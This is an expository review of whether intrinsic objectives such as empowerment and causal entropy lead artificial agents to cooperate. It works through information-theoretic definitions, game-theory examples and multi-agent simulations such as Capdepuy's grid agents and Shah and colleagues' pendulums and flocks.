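# Do Physics-Inspired Agent Objectives Such as Empowerment and Causal Entropy Favor Cooperation?

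## Entropy, information and what would count as cooperation

Most artificial agents, whether programs or robots, pursue a goal that somebody wrote for one task, such as winning a game or reaching a charging station. Some researchers have tried to replace such goals with general quantities from thermodynamics and information theory. Depending on the quantity, the agent keeps as much control over its future as it can, keeps as many futures open as it can, or keeps its observations close to what it expects. None of these objectives refers to other agents. But other agents open doors, block corridors and use up supplies, so an agent pursuing one of these objectives may help them, ignore them or take control away from them. Any help may come from the objective itself or from something a designer added.

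In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that designers had to build and adjust a new utility function (a rule that scores situations by how good they are) for each system. They wanted a universal one, and drew on examples of things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, power, a chimpanzee's high rank in its group and "mobility" in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player. Their companion paper, *Empowerment*, added the sugar around a bacterium, which lets it live longer and so reach more places. They proposed a quantity called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent can affect its world in ways it can perceive, and summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." A later survey, *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), illustrates the same intuition with a corkscrew,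 which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

Two years after the first papers, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, called such drives "universal utilities" and applied them to groups. They asked when collaborating gives two agents more control, whereas researchers studying collaboration usually ask when it earns more of a given reward. Their working hypothesis was that empowerment is non-zero-sum, so one agent can gain it without another losing it.

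The founding examples do not settle whether these objectives favor cooperation. A person with friends can do more than a hermit, which suggests that an agent seeking options would value company. But a chimpanzee can rank high only if others rank lower, and only one player can win a game of Othello. Klyubin and colleagues also list animals' striving for "domination and control" among their inspirations.

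### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, because a good guess is usually right. A two-headed coin has none. Four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits, and they give 2 bits whether the outcomes are four holidays or four disasters. The formula contains probabilities and no values.

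Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Take a panel with a red button, a green button and a lamp. The lamp shows the color of the button nine times in ten and the wrong color otherwise. If an agent presses each button half the time, the lamp's color has an entropy of 1 bit. To an observer who saw the press it has only 0.47 bits. The presses therefore carry about 0.53 bits into the lamp. A lamp that ignored the buttons would give 0, and one that always obeyed would give 1.

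If the lamp always turns the color the agent presses, but the agent only ever presses red, the mutual information is zero because nothing varies, even though the agent could control the lamp perfectly. A researcher therefore has to specify whether a figure measures the information an agent's actions do carry or the most they could carry. Information theorists call that maximum the channel capacity, and empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its own later observations.

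Mutual information also does not show what causes two agents' actions to be related. Two drivers who watch the same traffic light stop and start together, so much about one driver's actions can be inferred from the other's, even though neither has influenced the other.

Three families of objective build on these quantities.

| Family | What the agent maximizes or minimizes |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Maximizes how much its actions could change what it later observes |
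| Causal entropy | Maximizes the variety of paths that lie open from the present state within a fixed time |
| Free-energy minimization | Minimizes a bound on how surprising its observations are under its own model of the world |

Empowerment and causal entropy are closely related, and Salge and colleagues describe Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal-entropy proposal as a simpler "proto-empowerment". The two differ when many futures are possible but the agent can't control which one occurs, as with a leaf in the wind. Free-energy minimization is less closely related. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, a primer on such measures, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) point out that its "free energy" is an information-theoretic quantity, different from thermodynamic free energy. They add that the agent's model of the world also contains its prior preferences. These can introduce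 an outside goal, so free-energy minimization is only partly task-free.

In their usual form, all three objectives are egoistic, meaning that the designer computes them from the agent's own control, options or surprise. Klyubin and colleagues made this explicit by defining what an agent does solely by what that agent perceives, which excludes other agents' perceptions from the measure. "Egoistic" refers only to what goes into the formula, so an egoistic agent may still be very helpful when helping raises its own score. An other-directed objective includes someone else's control, options or payoff, as when an engineer trains a robot to maximize the control of the person it assists.

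Agents with the same universal objective need not want the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical goals from merely symmetric ones. Teammates who can only win a prize together have identical goals, while two people who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals. Two agents that each maximize their own empowerment have symmetric goals, because they apply the same formula to different inputs, and they are rivals at a doorway wide enough for only one.

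### Coordination, cooperation, costly help and disempowerment

The terms this literature uses for interactions between agents are easy to confuse. Chen and Prokopenko, for example, credit one information-theoretic drive with inducing "cooperative behaviour" and empowerment with "spontaneous coordination", and a reader could easily take these for the same finding. Biologists had this problem earlier, and West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) complained in *Social semantics* that researchers on social behavior used one term for several things and several terms for one thing, which led to disputes between people who didn't actually disagree.

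Coordination here means statistical dependence between agents' actions, whether or not anyone benefits. Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor and draw their next moves from the same stream of random numbers. Each time, both step toward the same wall, so neither gets past. Their moves share one full bit of mutual information per step, the most that two options allow. Neighboring atoms in a magnet line up in much the same way, and none of them benefits.

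A shared goal does not guarantee useful coordination either. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of moving left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When paired, the two specialized models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while unspecialized models failed in 2 of 40.

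Cooperation further requires that joint behavior leave each participant better off than acting separately would, by some stated measure. If A and B both need parts from behind a gate too heavy for either to lift alone, they cooperate by lifting it together. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the term similarly, for agents that seek ways to improve their joint welfare. Only the participants need to benefit, so sellers who agree to keep prices high are cooperating with one another even though their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues list such collusion among the ways systems of many agents fail.

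West and colleagues use a narrower definition of cooperation, in which natural selection must favor the behavior at least partly because of its effect on the recipient. This excludes one-way by-products, such as the benefit a dung beetle gets when an elephant empties its gut. For a designed agent, the nearest equivalent test is whether the other agent's benefit played any part in the objective or the training. The outcome-based definition above includes some by-products, so a result that meets it doesn't show where the benefit came from.

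Biologists call an act altruistic when the actor loses and the recipient gains, as when robot A holds a spring-loaded gate for robot B and makes its own delivery late. West and colleagues count losses and gains over a whole lifetime, so a favor is not altruistic if the actor later gets back more than it lost. For an artificial agent, the equivalent of a lifetime is the horizon, the number of future steps its objective covers. Holding the gate can be a net loss for A over ten steps but a net gain over a thousand.

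Disempowerment is a fall in one agent's empowerment caused by another agent's behavior. Suppose agent B is in a room with four exits and tries each equally often. Its choices then carry 2 bits of information about where it ends up. If agent A, tidying for its own convenience, leaves crates in front of two exits, half of B's attempts leave it in the room, and its choices carry only 1.5 bits. If A blocks all four exits, they carry none. A can do this without hostile intent or even knowing that B exists. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives an office example, in which a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms and makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work.

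Control and benefit can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that A picks B up each morning and carries it to the right address. B's parcels arrive sooner, but B's commands no longer affect where it goes, so A has helped B with its deliveries while disempowering it. Yang and colleagues make a related point against measures that count only which states an agent can reach, because those states can remain reachable entirely because of what others do.

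### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard test of cooperation under conflicting interests is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells can each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, and yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. In the common version that New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* sets out, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's points first:

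| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when both would have got 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the dilemma by the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values, with temptation (5) above reward (3) above punishment (1) above the "sucker" payoff (0). Mutual defection is then the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player gains by changing its move alone. An ordinary exchange has the same structure. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill and Rose each prefer the other's cap to their own but would most like to have both.

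In the heavy gate example, both robots want the gate up, so a purely selfish agent will lift as readily as an altruistic one, provided that it understands the situation and expects its partner to lift too. Success is therefore evidence of competence, but we can infer very little from it about how the agent would treat a partner whose interests conflicted with its own. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accordingly calls the fully shared goal "a particularly easy case".

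Some games are harder than the gate but easier than the prisoner's dilemma, and Dafoe and colleagues sort them by what would solve them. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by going after a stag together, but each is safer hunting hare alone. Talking is enough to solve this game, because a hunter who believes the other will hunt stag wants to do the same. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talk may fail, but a driver who can credibly commit to going straight will make the other swerve. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player would rather break a promise to cooperate. Sustaining cooperation requires either a binding conditional commitment or repeated play in which defecting now leads to losses later. A result from a repeated game therefore reflects both the objective and the repetition, and an experimenter has to separate their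 effects.

Changing the objective also works if the change is large enough. Suppose a player adds to its own points the other player's points multiplied by a weight w. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so cooperating is better if w exceeds two-thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w exceeds one-quarter. A player with w above two-thirds will therefore cooperate whatever the other does, and no longer faces a dilemma. This is why cooperation by an agent with an other-directed objective is much less surprising than cooperation by an egoistic one.

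Points in a game affect an empowerment maximizer's choices only if they change what it can later do or observe. Before a physics-inspired agent can play, a researcher must therefore decide how the payoffs affect its options or expectations, and any cooperation may result from that decision.

### What to ask of each result

Whether an objective favors cooperation depends on four things that experimenters choose, or at least could report.

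- **Whose future does the objective count?** It may be the agent's own, one user's, or everybody's. Yang and colleagues study assistants that serve one person while bystanders (agents who share the space but whom nobody is assisting) stay out of the formula, so "other-directed" is not yet a full answer.
- **Do the agents' interests conflict in the test?** If they do not, joint success is what a competent egoist would produce anyway.
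- **Does the other agent end up with more control or less?** Its score in the task cannot stand in for this, as the robot that gets carried to its address shows.
- **Against what baseline?** Yang and colleagues compare a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment, for instance one that acts at random.

The choice of baseline can determine whether the same action counts as helping or harming B. In the room with four exits, A's two crates leave B with half a bit less than if A had stayed away. But compared with a careless robot that blocks three exits and leaves B with 0.81 bits, the same two crates count as a gain of about 0.69 bits.

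## Empowerment and what a shared world does to it

In the room with four exits, B tried every exit equally often, and its choices carried 1.5 bits once A's crates blocked two exits. If B tried the blocked exits less often, so that it left by each free exit a third of the time and stayed in the room the remaining third, its choices would carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. No other way of choosing carries more, so B's empowerment in that room is about 1.58 bits, and the crates reduce it by about 0.42 bits rather than half a bit.

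### Counting what an agent could do

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment over n steps as

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ₊₁).

The A's are n actions in a row, and Sₙ₊₁ is the agent's sensor reading right after the last of them. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution over action sequences. To compute empowerment, a researcher first works out how likely each sequence is to produce each final reading. Those probabilities define a noisy channel from actions to sensor. The researcher then searches for the distribution that makes the final reading carry the most information about which sequence the agent chose. In a deterministic world, no search is needed. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

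Klyubin and colleagues work this out for an agent on an endless square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four neighboring cells or stay put, and its sensor shows its position. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 cells (3.70 bits), and in five steps 61 cells (5.93 bits). The 3,125 possible five-step sequences all end in one of those 61 cells, and extra routes to the same cell don't increase empowerment.

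The next experiment adds a box to the grid. A box that can't move gets in the agent's way, and near it the five-step value drops to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises the value to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now controls two positions instead of one. If the agent can't see the box, being able to push it adds nothing.

Another agent can resemble either box. It may block the first agent's way, or it may be something the first agent can see and push, in which case its presence raises an egoistic agent's score. The formula does not distinguish between agents and boxes. Klyubin and colleagues also suggest that places within a predator's reach would score lower, because all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect and its empowerment is therefore zero.

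All of these figures measure potential control. The mix of action sequences that achieves the maximum is used to score the agent's situation, and the agent need not act on it. An empowerment-maximizing agent usually chooses the next action that leads to the highest-scoring situation. On the grid, it may therefore stand still next to the box permanently and never use its 7.79 bits of control.

The control that empowerment measures may also be useless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. If a robot blocks the goals but lets the person flip seven switches irrelevant to them, the person has 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot instead freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they like, the person has only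 3.70 bits.

In the original definition, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, extended the definition to agents that adjust their later actions to what they have seen, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from this more general version. The two versions agree when there is only one step, as in most of what follows.

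### Two switches and one lamp

On many staircases, a switch at the bottom and a switch at the top control the same lamp. Suppose A is at one and B is at the other, and each can flip its switch or leave it alone. If exactly one of them flips, the lamp changes. If both flip or neither does, it stays as it was. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or" (XOR).

To find A's empowerment, a researcher has to decide what B is doing in the meantime. The usual method, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also follow, is to average over B's behavior:

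p(r|a) = Σ p(b) p(r|a,b),

where r is what happens to the lamp. B's behavior thereby becomes part of A's channel, much like the weather. Someone who knows what A did is still unsure about the lamp, and exactly as unsure as they are about B. The lamp's own uncertainty is at most 1 bit, which A reaches by flipping half the time. So

A's empowerment = 1 − H(B).

| How often B flips | A's empowerment |
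|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit |
| One time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| One time in four | 0.19 bits |
| Half the time | 0 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

A has as much control in the last row as in the first, because A can allow for a B that always flips. A loses control when it doesn't know whether B will flip. If B flips one time in ten, A has exactly as much control as the person in the earlier example whose lamp showed the wrong color one time in ten, but the errors now come from another agent instead of faulty wiring.

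An egoistic agent therefore gains when its neighbor is predictable. B can be predictable by leaving its switch alone or by agreeing on a plan with A. If both see some signal C before they act, A's empowerment becomes 1 − H(B|C), so B can keep flipping its switch according to a coin toss as long as A sees the coin first. But A would get the same full bit by taping down B's switch. Restraint, agreement and sabotage all give A 1 bit, and only B's score distinguishes them, since B has no empowerment when its switch is taped down.

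If both agents leave their switches alone, each has 1 bit of empowerment. The total of 2 bits can exceed the 1 bit that the lamp can carry because each figure measures what one agent could do while the other stays still. If A flips its switch at random, B's empowerment drops to zero. If both flip at random, neither has any empowerment, but together they still determine the lamp's state completely. The pair therefore has 1 bit of influence that neither agent has alone, which Capdepuy calls synergy.

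The agents can share the lamp by taking turns. In Capdepuy's version, a common signal lets each agent use its switch half the time, while the other keeps still. Each then gets an average of half a bit per step into the lamp. Without a signal, the best they can do on equal terms is for each to flip about one time in eight, which gives each about 0.21 bits. Turn-taking more than doubles that, and it takes very little coordination in the statistical sense, since the two agents' actions share only about 0.12 bits of mutual information.

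### The multiple-access channel

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, study such situations in general. They borrow a model from communications engineering called the multiple-access channel, in which several senders transmit to one receiver, like phones calling the same mast. The senders are the agents' actions A and B, and the receiver is the next state of the world, R, which both agents see in full. (In a newer model, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, give each agent its own receiver and treat the others' actions as interference.)

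The paper compares two capacities of the pair. The independent capacity, which the paper calls "total", is the most information that A and B can together put into R when each chooses without regard to the other:

C_ind = max I(A,B;R) over all p(a)p(b).

The joint capacity is the same maximum when their choices may depend on each other in any way:

C_joint = max I(A,B;R) over all p(a,b).

Independent choice is a special case of joint choice, so the joint capacity is never lower. Where it is higher, coordination gives the pair more influence over the world.

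The binary erasure channel shows how coordination can increase the information two agents jointly send. Each agent raises a hand or doesn't, and the channel outputs only the number of raised hands. If each agent tosses a coin to decide, the count is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. If they instead arrange to match two-thirds of the time, the three counts become equally likely and the pair gets log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. This gain of 0.085 bits is slightly larger than the mutual information between the agents' actions, which is only 0.082 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues say they don't know why, but they suspect that the shared information somehow counts twice.

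They sort channels into three classes by what coordination can do.

| Class | Example | Independent capacity | Joint capacity | What coordination adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interfering | Each agent has its own lamp | 2 bits | 2 bits | Nothing |
| Weakly interfering | Two switches, one lamp (XOR) | 1 bit | 1 bit | New ways to divide the same total, such as half a bit each |
| Strongly interfering | Counting raised hands | 1.5 bits | About 1.585 bits | A larger total |

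With separate lamps coordination can only do harm. If B copies A, two lamps that could have carried 2 bits carry 1.

The largest relative gain in the paper comes from a lamp that turns red if both agents press red, turns green if both press green, and picks a color at random if they disagree. Together, the agents can transmit half a bit through the lamp's color when they act independently, and a full bit when they always press the same color. Capdepuy and colleagues searched a space of about 1.5 million small channels and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity.

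The paper also proves that, despite these gains, coordination adds nothing to the information that comes from the agents themselves. Suppose the agents coordinate by watching a common signal C, and count only their "original" information, meaning whatever they put into the world that an observer of C could not have predicted. For any given value of C, the agents choose independently, so they can contribute at most the independent capacity, and averaging over the values of C cannot raise that maximum. In the example of the red and green lamp, two agents that always press the color the signal shows control the lamp perfectly as a pair, but the signal determines the color, so the extra control belongs to whoever sets the signal.

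### Two agents in a corridor

Capdepuy and colleagues also apply the model to a setting closer to a physical one. Two agents stand in a corridor one tile wide and move at the same time. An agent can't enter a tile where the other is standing still, and if the two try to swap places, both stay where they are. If both step toward the same empty tile, one of them, chosen at random, gets it. The table lists the pair's independent capacity first and its joint capacity second, in bits.

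| Starting position | Left and right only | Left, right and stay |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 / 2 | 2.5 / about 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2 / 2 | about 2.92 / 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 2 / 2 | about 3.17 / about 3.17 |

When the agents can only go left or right, they have four combinations of moves. Even if they start out touching, each combination leads to a different outcome: both shift left, both shift right, they part, or they bump and stay put. The four outcomes give 2 bits, which coordination cannot increase. The paper calls this channel non-interfering, even though the agents can collide, because a collision is still distinguishable from the other outcomes.

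The option to stay changes this. Two touching agents now have nine combinations of moves but only six outcomes, because four of the combinations leave both agents where they were. Agents that choose independently cannot make all six outcomes equally likely, so they reach at most 2.5 bits. A coordinated pair can, which gives them log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. When one empty tile separates the agents, the only wasted combination is both stepping into the gap. If they follow a rule never to do that, they have eight outcomes, each fully under their control, and 3 bits.

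The gains are small, around 3 percent in both cases. They also depend on a seemingly minor detail of the agents' bodies, so one can't tell at a glance whether coordination will help in a given situation.

### Would such agents coordinate of their own accord?

Capdepuy and colleagues infer that agents driven by empowerment should show "spontaneous coordination of their actions", since they have more potential influence when they coordinate, or at least when they know something about each other's next moves. The example of the lamp that picks at random when the agents disagree gives this some support. A's own empowerment is 0.19 bits if B presses at random and 0.32 bits if B follows a plan that A knows.

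But A won't necessarily stick to one. In a one-step channel, A's empowerment depends on how the world responds and on what B does. A's actual choice of action doesn't affect it, because the formula uses the best possible mix of actions instead, a point Capdepuy makes in the thesis. Being predictable therefore helps B without changing A's own empowerment, so an egoistic maximizer has no reason to do it or to avoid it.

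An agent can change the situation it will be in next, and in the corridor this works against cooperation. If A can stay or move and is next to a B that keeps still, A has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. One tile further away, it has three, or 1.58 bits. For the pair, coordinating while touching adds 0.08 bits, but standing two tiles apart takes them from 2.5 to 3.17 bits without coordination. The paper mentions moving to a non-interfering situation as an alternative when one is available. By its own numbers that option is much better, and it would produce two agents that ignore each other.

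A higher joint capacity also does not determine which agent gets the control. In Capdepuy's thesis, the two agents in the hand-counting channel can each contribute at most about 0.52 bits individually at equal rates, with or without a common signal. The extra 0.085 bits are available only to the pair as a unit. A single robot with two arms, which the paper's model also covers, would gain them, but two separate egoists would not.

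The model also assumes that the signal already exists. Real agents would have to build one from things they both observe, and signaling through the world would use up some of the capacity they were trying to increase. Capdepuy and colleagues leave this problem to later work, along with worlds with memory and agents that see only part of what happens.

The thesis partly covers worlds with memory, where today's action affects tomorrow's options, starting with two small examples. In the first, A and B stand outside a bathroom with room for one, and each can stay where it is or move in or out. While the bathroom is empty, both have 1 bit of empowerment. If B goes in, A has none, because it can only wait. An egoistic A therefore goes in first, which keeps its own 1 bit but leaves B with none. The second example replaces the bathroom with a well that nobody can leave without help. Both agents now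 do best by staying out, so their interests agree. But if B is already in the well, A has 1 bit whether or not it pulls B out, so it has no incentive to help if it looks only one step ahead.

Capdepuy then looked for Nash equilibria in two similarly small games in which both agents act at once and each one's payoff is its own empowerment. The first resembles the bathroom. Its world has two states, one in which A has most of the control and one in which B does. In the only equilibrium, each agent gets about 0.06 bits, although both could have had about 0.15. Each agent pulls toward the state it prefers, and both end up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

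In the second game both agents prefer the same state, but egoists may still get stuck at a poor equilibrium. There are four equilibria, worth about 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 and 0.50 bits to each agent. Coordination, measured by how closely the agents' actions match, is a bad guide to how well they do. It is 0.72 bits at the best equilibrium, zero at the second best, and highest at the worst. Capdepuy notes that this figure depends largely on how the actions are labeled. In the best solution both agents choose action 1 to leave the bad state and action 0 to stay in the good one, so their actions vary together. If the same action worked in both states, the agents would do equally well with no measured coordination.

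The hardest test has two climbers on a mountain with six levels. An agent can drop from the top to any level below, so a higher position gives it more options. A climber alone gets up a level one time in ten, but with help from a partner just above, it succeeds seven times in ten. The climbers should therefore take turns going ahead and pulling each other up. Capdepuy used a randomized search to improve their behavior in two ways. For comparison, random behavior gives each climber about 0.05 bits of empowerment.

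When each climber's behavior was adjusted in turn to raise its own empowerment, the search never settled. It cycled among solutions such as one worth 0.66 bits per climber with no coordination and another worth 1.10 bits with a little. When the search instead raised the sum of both climbers' empowerment, it mostly converged on 1.55 bits each, with heavy coordination. Both searches used the same mountain and climbers, and differed in whose empowerment the objective counted. Capdepuy cautions that the result may be due to the search method or to the single-step horizon, which is too short for a climber to see that a partner it helps now could help it later.

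## Simulations of agents that each maximize their own empowerment

In Capdepuy's mountain simulation, a search algorithm chose the two climbers' behavior before they set off. In other simulations, which have between two and a thousand agents, each agent chooses its moves as it goes, based on its own empowerment.

### Colliding agents on a grid

The earliest of these simulations are in a 2007 paper by Capdepuy and colleagues, who at first only measured empowerment. Two agents move on an 8-by-8 grid whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Each has a rigid L-shaped body, and a move fails if it would make the bodies overlap. The researchers varied the size of the bodies and how much each agent senses of the other's position, from nothing to all 6 bits.

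Agents gained no empowerment if they could collide but not sense each other, or sense each other but not collide. When they could do both, empowerment rose with the amount of shared information. It also rose with body size up to a point, then fell once the agents were so big that they could hardly move. Capdepuy and colleagues concluded that a gain requires both interaction and shared information, and that this would be "a natural drive toward collective behaviour."

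That conclusion depends on the version of empowerment used in this experiment, called "blind" because it ignores where the agent starts. On a grid that wraps around, an agent that starts at a random tile and steps right could still be anywhere, so its final position gives no information about which way it stepped. Collisions change this slightly, because an agent that has just tried to step right is more likely than usual to have the other agent immediately to its right. It can notice this only if it senses the other agent. All the empowerment in this experiment therefore comes from collisions, which explains why both conditions were necessary and why the values stay below 0.016 bits. An agent that knew its starting tile could tell its four moves apart without the other agent. With a noiseless sensor, that would give it 2 bits of empowerment, and the other agent would mostly be in its way,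 as in the corridor.

In the second experiment, up to about a hundred agents wander at random on a larger grid, and each senses only how many others are nearby in four directions. Empowerment peaks at intermediate densities and is lowest when the grid is almost empty or almost full, because a lone agent has nothing to sense and a crowded one can't move. When Capdepuy and colleagues made the measure account for the agent's current sensor reading, the best density also depended on the sensor's range. Since these sensors detect only other agents, having some others nearby was bound to increase empowerment. Agents that could also see walls or landmarks would presumably depend less on having others nearby.

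The agents act on their empowerment only in the third experiment. A thousand of them start at random places on a wrap-around grid of 100 by 100 tiles, and each senses the number of agents in the 7 by 7 square around it. They move at random for the first epoch of a million moves. The program then calculates the empowerment associated with each sensor reading, and from then on the agents move toward the readings with the highest values. After each later epoch, the program adds the new statistics to the old ones and updates these values. The agents' moves therefore affect the values that guide their later moves.

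In the run the paper illustrates, agents begin to form dense clusters around epoch 60, and rings of agents later surround them. Empowerment climbs until about epoch 130, but by epoch 147 the clusters are fading as agents drift away. Another reorganization starts around epoch 700, and this time empowerment rises slowly for hundreds of epochs. In other runs, the agents formed pulsing clusters or split the grid into regions of different density. Every stable structure the experimenters had seen so far eventually gave way to another, possibly because the scores include data from all earlier epochs, so the agents partly respond to conditions that no longer exist.

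According to Salge and colleagues, the clusters form because an agent needs others nearby to have anything to sense, but also needs room to move.

Capdepuy and colleagues suggest that maximizing empowerment may be "a good intrinsic drive toward collaborative behaviour." The clusters are a form of coordination, but they count as cooperation only if every agent gains. The paper calculates empowerment from statistics for the whole population, which can improve even if an agent stuck in the middle of a cluster loses nearly all its control. The agents also value one another only as something to sense, much as the lone agent on the grid valued its pushable box.

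Looking back over this work and Capdepuy's thesis, Salge and colleagues describe three kinds of outcome when agents selfishly maximize empowerment:

- **Conflict:** one agent can gain only at another's expense, as in a zero-sum game. The bathroom with room for one comes close to this.
- **Mutual gain:** selfish behavior leads to high empowerment overall.
- **Equilibrium:** the agents' strategies settle into something like a Nash equilibrium, which can be good or bad for them.

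They note that nobody had yet worked out formally which situations lead to which outcome.

### Treating other agents as noise

In April 2026, Shah and colleagues tested whether the outcome depends on the agents' relative strength. They also used continuous motion instead of grids, so an agent could vary how hard it pushed.

Their model borrows the interference channel from communications engineering. An example is several pairs of people talking by radio on the same frequency. Each listener wants to hear only their own partner, and everyone else's speech is noise. In the model, an agent's actions correspond to the speech, and its own later sensor reading corresponds to what the listener hears.

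For an agent that senses a single number, such as an angle, the formula for empowerment reduces to

E = ½ log₂(1 + S / (N + I)).

S is the variance that the agent's own pushes can produce in its later sensor reading, N is the variance of the sensor noise, and I is the variance that other agents' pushes add. Suppose S is 3 and N is 1. If no other agents are present, the agent's empowerment is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. A neighbor that raises I to 2 reduces this to ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit. The designers also have to limit how hard each agent can push, because otherwise S, and therefore empowerment, could grow without bound.

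With several agents, each one's best mix of pushes may depend on everyone else's. Shah and colleagues solve this with a procedure called iterative water-filling:

1. Predict how the system would move if nobody pushed. Then calculate how much a small push by each agent, at each moment, would change every agent's later reading.
2. Give each agent a provisional mix of pushes within its power limit.
3. Take one agent, count everybody else's pushes as noise, and find the mix that carries the most information into its own reading. If it senses several things, it divides its power among them like water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor. Power goes first to the channels with the least noise and reaches the noisier ones only if there is enough of it.
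4. Do the same for every other agent, and go round again until the mixes stop changing.
5. Calculate each agent's empowerment. Each agent then makes the real push that most increases the score it cares about, and the procedure starts again from the new state.

When the mixes stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium, because no agent could raise its empowerment by changing its own mix. The mixes only serve to measure empowerment, so this equilibrium doesn't mean that the agents have reached an agreement. How they treat each other depends on the real pushes in the last step. In both of the paper's experiments, each agent senses only one angle and so has only one channel to put its power into, which makes its best mix the same whatever the others do.

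The paper's two kinds of agent also differ at that step. An egoistic agent makes the push that most increases its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent makes the push that most increases the empowerment of another agent that the designers choose. Everything else can stay the same, so comparing the two isolates the effect of whose empowerment the agent tries to increase.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

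The smaller experiment has two pendulums side by side, with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent controls a motor at the hinge of its own pendulum, senses its own angle, and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. A pendulum offers the most control when it is balanced upright, because a slight push then decides which way it falls, whereas a hanging pendulum swings back. Both egoists therefore try to get their pendulums upright. Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque (turning force) of each motor and counted a pendulum as "up" if it was within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical.

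When one agent is much stronger, it tends to reach the top and stay there, and the tendon keeps the weaker agent from getting up. As with the crates in front of the exits, the stronger agent obstructs the weaker one even though its objective doesn't refer to the other agent. When the agents have similar strength, both can end up standing. If both have less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither gets up.

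Shah and colleagues call the outcome with both pendulums upright cooperation, but each agent generally has less empowerment there than a dominant agent has when the strengths are very unequal. An egoist would score higher as the dominant partner, and it shares the upright position only when it can't dominate. This is probably because, in the formula, a partner that can push harder also adds more interference.

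It's also unclear whether the two upright agents are better off than they would be separately, because the paper compares only pendulums joined by the tendon and doesn't measure each one alone. A strong enough agent might reach the top more easily without a partner. Without measurements of single pendulums, it's hard to say how much empowerment the weaker agent loses to a dominant one.

There is much clearer evidence of help in the altruistic version, where the right-hand agent maximizes the left-hand agent's empowerment and the left-hand agent remains egoistic. The left pendulum gets up over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it could not right itself when both agents were egoists. Giving the right-hand agent more torque extends this range further, whereas with two egoists it made the left agent more likely to stay down. The bodies and the tendon are the same in both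 versions, so the difference comes from the objective.

### A flock that splits into two streams

The larger experiment starts from the Vicsek model, a standard physics model of flocking in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns toward the average heading of its neighbors. Under these rules alone, the flock soon moves in one direction. Shah and colleagues gave each of 125 agents some control over its turning and a sensor for its heading, then let each maximize its own empowerment.

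In the ordinary flock, average empowerment falls steadily as the agents align. An agent surrounded by others on the same course can steer away, but its neighbors' influence pulls it back. The egoistic agents keep much more of their empowerment. Starting from random headings, they form thin filaments and then, by about 200 seconds, a single band that wraps around the whole space. Agents in the band travel in two opposing streams.

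Physicists measure alignment with an order parameter, the length of the average heading, which is 1 if all agents fly the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out. The ordinary flock approaches 1, while the egoistic flock stays near 0 despite being highly organized, because its two opposite streams cancel out. Each agent significantly affects only its near neighbors, so this structure spreads through the flock without any agent aiming for it.

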